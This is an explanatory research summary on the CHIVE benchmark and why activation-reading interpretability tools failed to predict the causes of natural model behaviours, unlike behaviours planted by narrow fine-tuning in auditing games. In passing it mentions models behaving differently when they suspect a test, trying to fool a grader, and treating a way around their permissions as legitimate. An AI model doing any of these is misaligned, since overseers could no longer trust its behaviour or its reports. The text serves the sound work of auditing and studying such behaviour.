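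The team did not test circuits, attribution graphs or any other method that reads the model's weights. They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, in which case tools would need access to weights or circuits. It is also possible that activations contain the information but current tools fail to extract it. Gradient-based attribution seems an obvious method to test next, because it estimates how much each part of the original prompt affects the answer without running the edited prompt, and because RelP was the only interpretability tool that clearly helped in Zhong and colleagues' game. The researchers would have to decide whether the rule allows it, since a gradient estimates the effect of a small intervention.

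Nobody knows the best score a read-only predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. If 0.81 were close to that limit, no tool could have helped much. Some evidence suggests that Opus had not reached the limit. The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. On new, unfiltered claims, its AUROC was 0.015 higher than Opus's on the same transcripts, and a much larger Qwen model trained the same way beat Opus by 0.033. On the filtered claims, neither Qwen model was clearly ahead of Opus.

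This training also did not seem to give the models any special insight into themselves. The team's follow-up post, *training models to predict and explain their in the wild*, reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. When the team instead trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. They helped weak predictors such as Gemma-3-12B but made strong ones such as Opus 4.8 less accurate.

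A high score in CHIVE has no direct use, because anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and see what the model does. The test stands in for questions that nobody can check this way. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, for example to judge whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Marks, commenting on the forum version, considers CHIVE a fair test on which the tools could plausibly have helped, and became less confident in the tools as a result. But Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable where experiments on inputs and outputs are difficult. To find out whether a model refrains from killing someone because it suspects a test, researchers would need a convincing scenario in which it could kill someone, and such scenarios are very hard to build.

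The behaviours in system cards are also more complex than most of those in CHIVE, which include coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. A model may represent an attempt to fool a grader more distinctly than a slip about a range of numbers. Still, failure on simple behaviours with a checkable cause is a reason to doubt the tools on harder cases. System cards often describe what a model believed, for example that it saw a way around its permissions as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief, which is again a claim about a changed situation. The blog version of *Would this change your answer?* concludes that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence. It adds that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

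### Why planted behaviours are easier

All three tools had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. The team's explanation is that narrow fine-tuning makes concepts active where the text gives no reason for them. If a model has learned to hint at the word "gold", the concept is active even when the conversation has nothing to do with gold. An investigator can look at the activations at the start of the model's turn and pick out the concepts that have no source in the text. With randomNum, the prompt contains the words "max" and "min", along with everything else that might have caused the error, so nothing in the activations stands out.

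*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how strong these traces can be. The researchers ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. The tokens associated with this average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these tokens included "culinary". An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying details.

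Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of this trace. But Szablewski and colleagues found that doing so had no consistent effect on how often activation oracles succeeded, so it may not be enough to make a planted behaviour resemble a natural one.

The auditing games differ from CHIVE in the type of question as well as the origin of the behaviour. An investigator in a game has to name a hidden trait, while a predictor in CHIVE has to judge whether one thing causes another. The game of Zhong and colleagues combines a planted rule with a prediction task, and the SAE and transcoder tools did not reliably help there either. This suggests the type of question matters too. Researchers could separate the two factors by running CHIVE on fine-tuned models and asking about edits that affect the planted behaviour.

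### Generating hypotheses and choosing between them

In CHIVE, the predictor judges whether a given hypothesis is right. Defenders of these tools say they are mainly useful earlier, when an investigator has no hypothesis yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for ideas and then checking those ideas by other methods. They give the example of a model that answered an English message in Russian. They argue that an investigator would have struggled to think of the right question to put to an oracle, whereas the NLA description mentioned the user's supposed nationality without needing a question.

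Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks tested this defence on four case studies from the NLA paper, which Kantamneni, Ong and Marks had co-written. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five most likely explanations, ten times each. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared. A judge then checked whether the explanations included the cause that the NLA had helped to find.

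| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1, in first three guesses | Opus 4.5, in first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English message in another language | Training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports the right sum when a tool returned a wrong one | The model had already worked out the sum | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model picks the rhyme before writing the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
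| Repeats a wrong answer against its own reasoning | The model memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The result weakens the claim that these causes could not be found without an NLA, but it rests on only four cases. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced the details they included. The couplet is also a poor test of guessing, because Anthropic had published the finding about rhymes for an earlier model, and that finding may have been in the guessing models' training data.

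When the cause is among the first three guesses, the investigator still has three guesses to check. Checking can be quick if it only takes editing a prompt, but finding faulty training data may take a long search, and a tool that ranked the right guess first would save much of that work. The team expects that a frontier model can almost always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, choosing between hypotheses is the harder task. CHIVE measures performance on that task, and the tools did not improve it.

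The team accepts that the tools can still generate useful hypotheses in other settings, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual readings or investigating a fine-tuned model. Nobody has yet tested the defence directly on natural behaviour. Researchers could do so by giving two groups of agents the same unexplained behaviours and the same limit on prompt edits, providing only one group with an NLA, and counting how many edits each group needs to find a verified cause.
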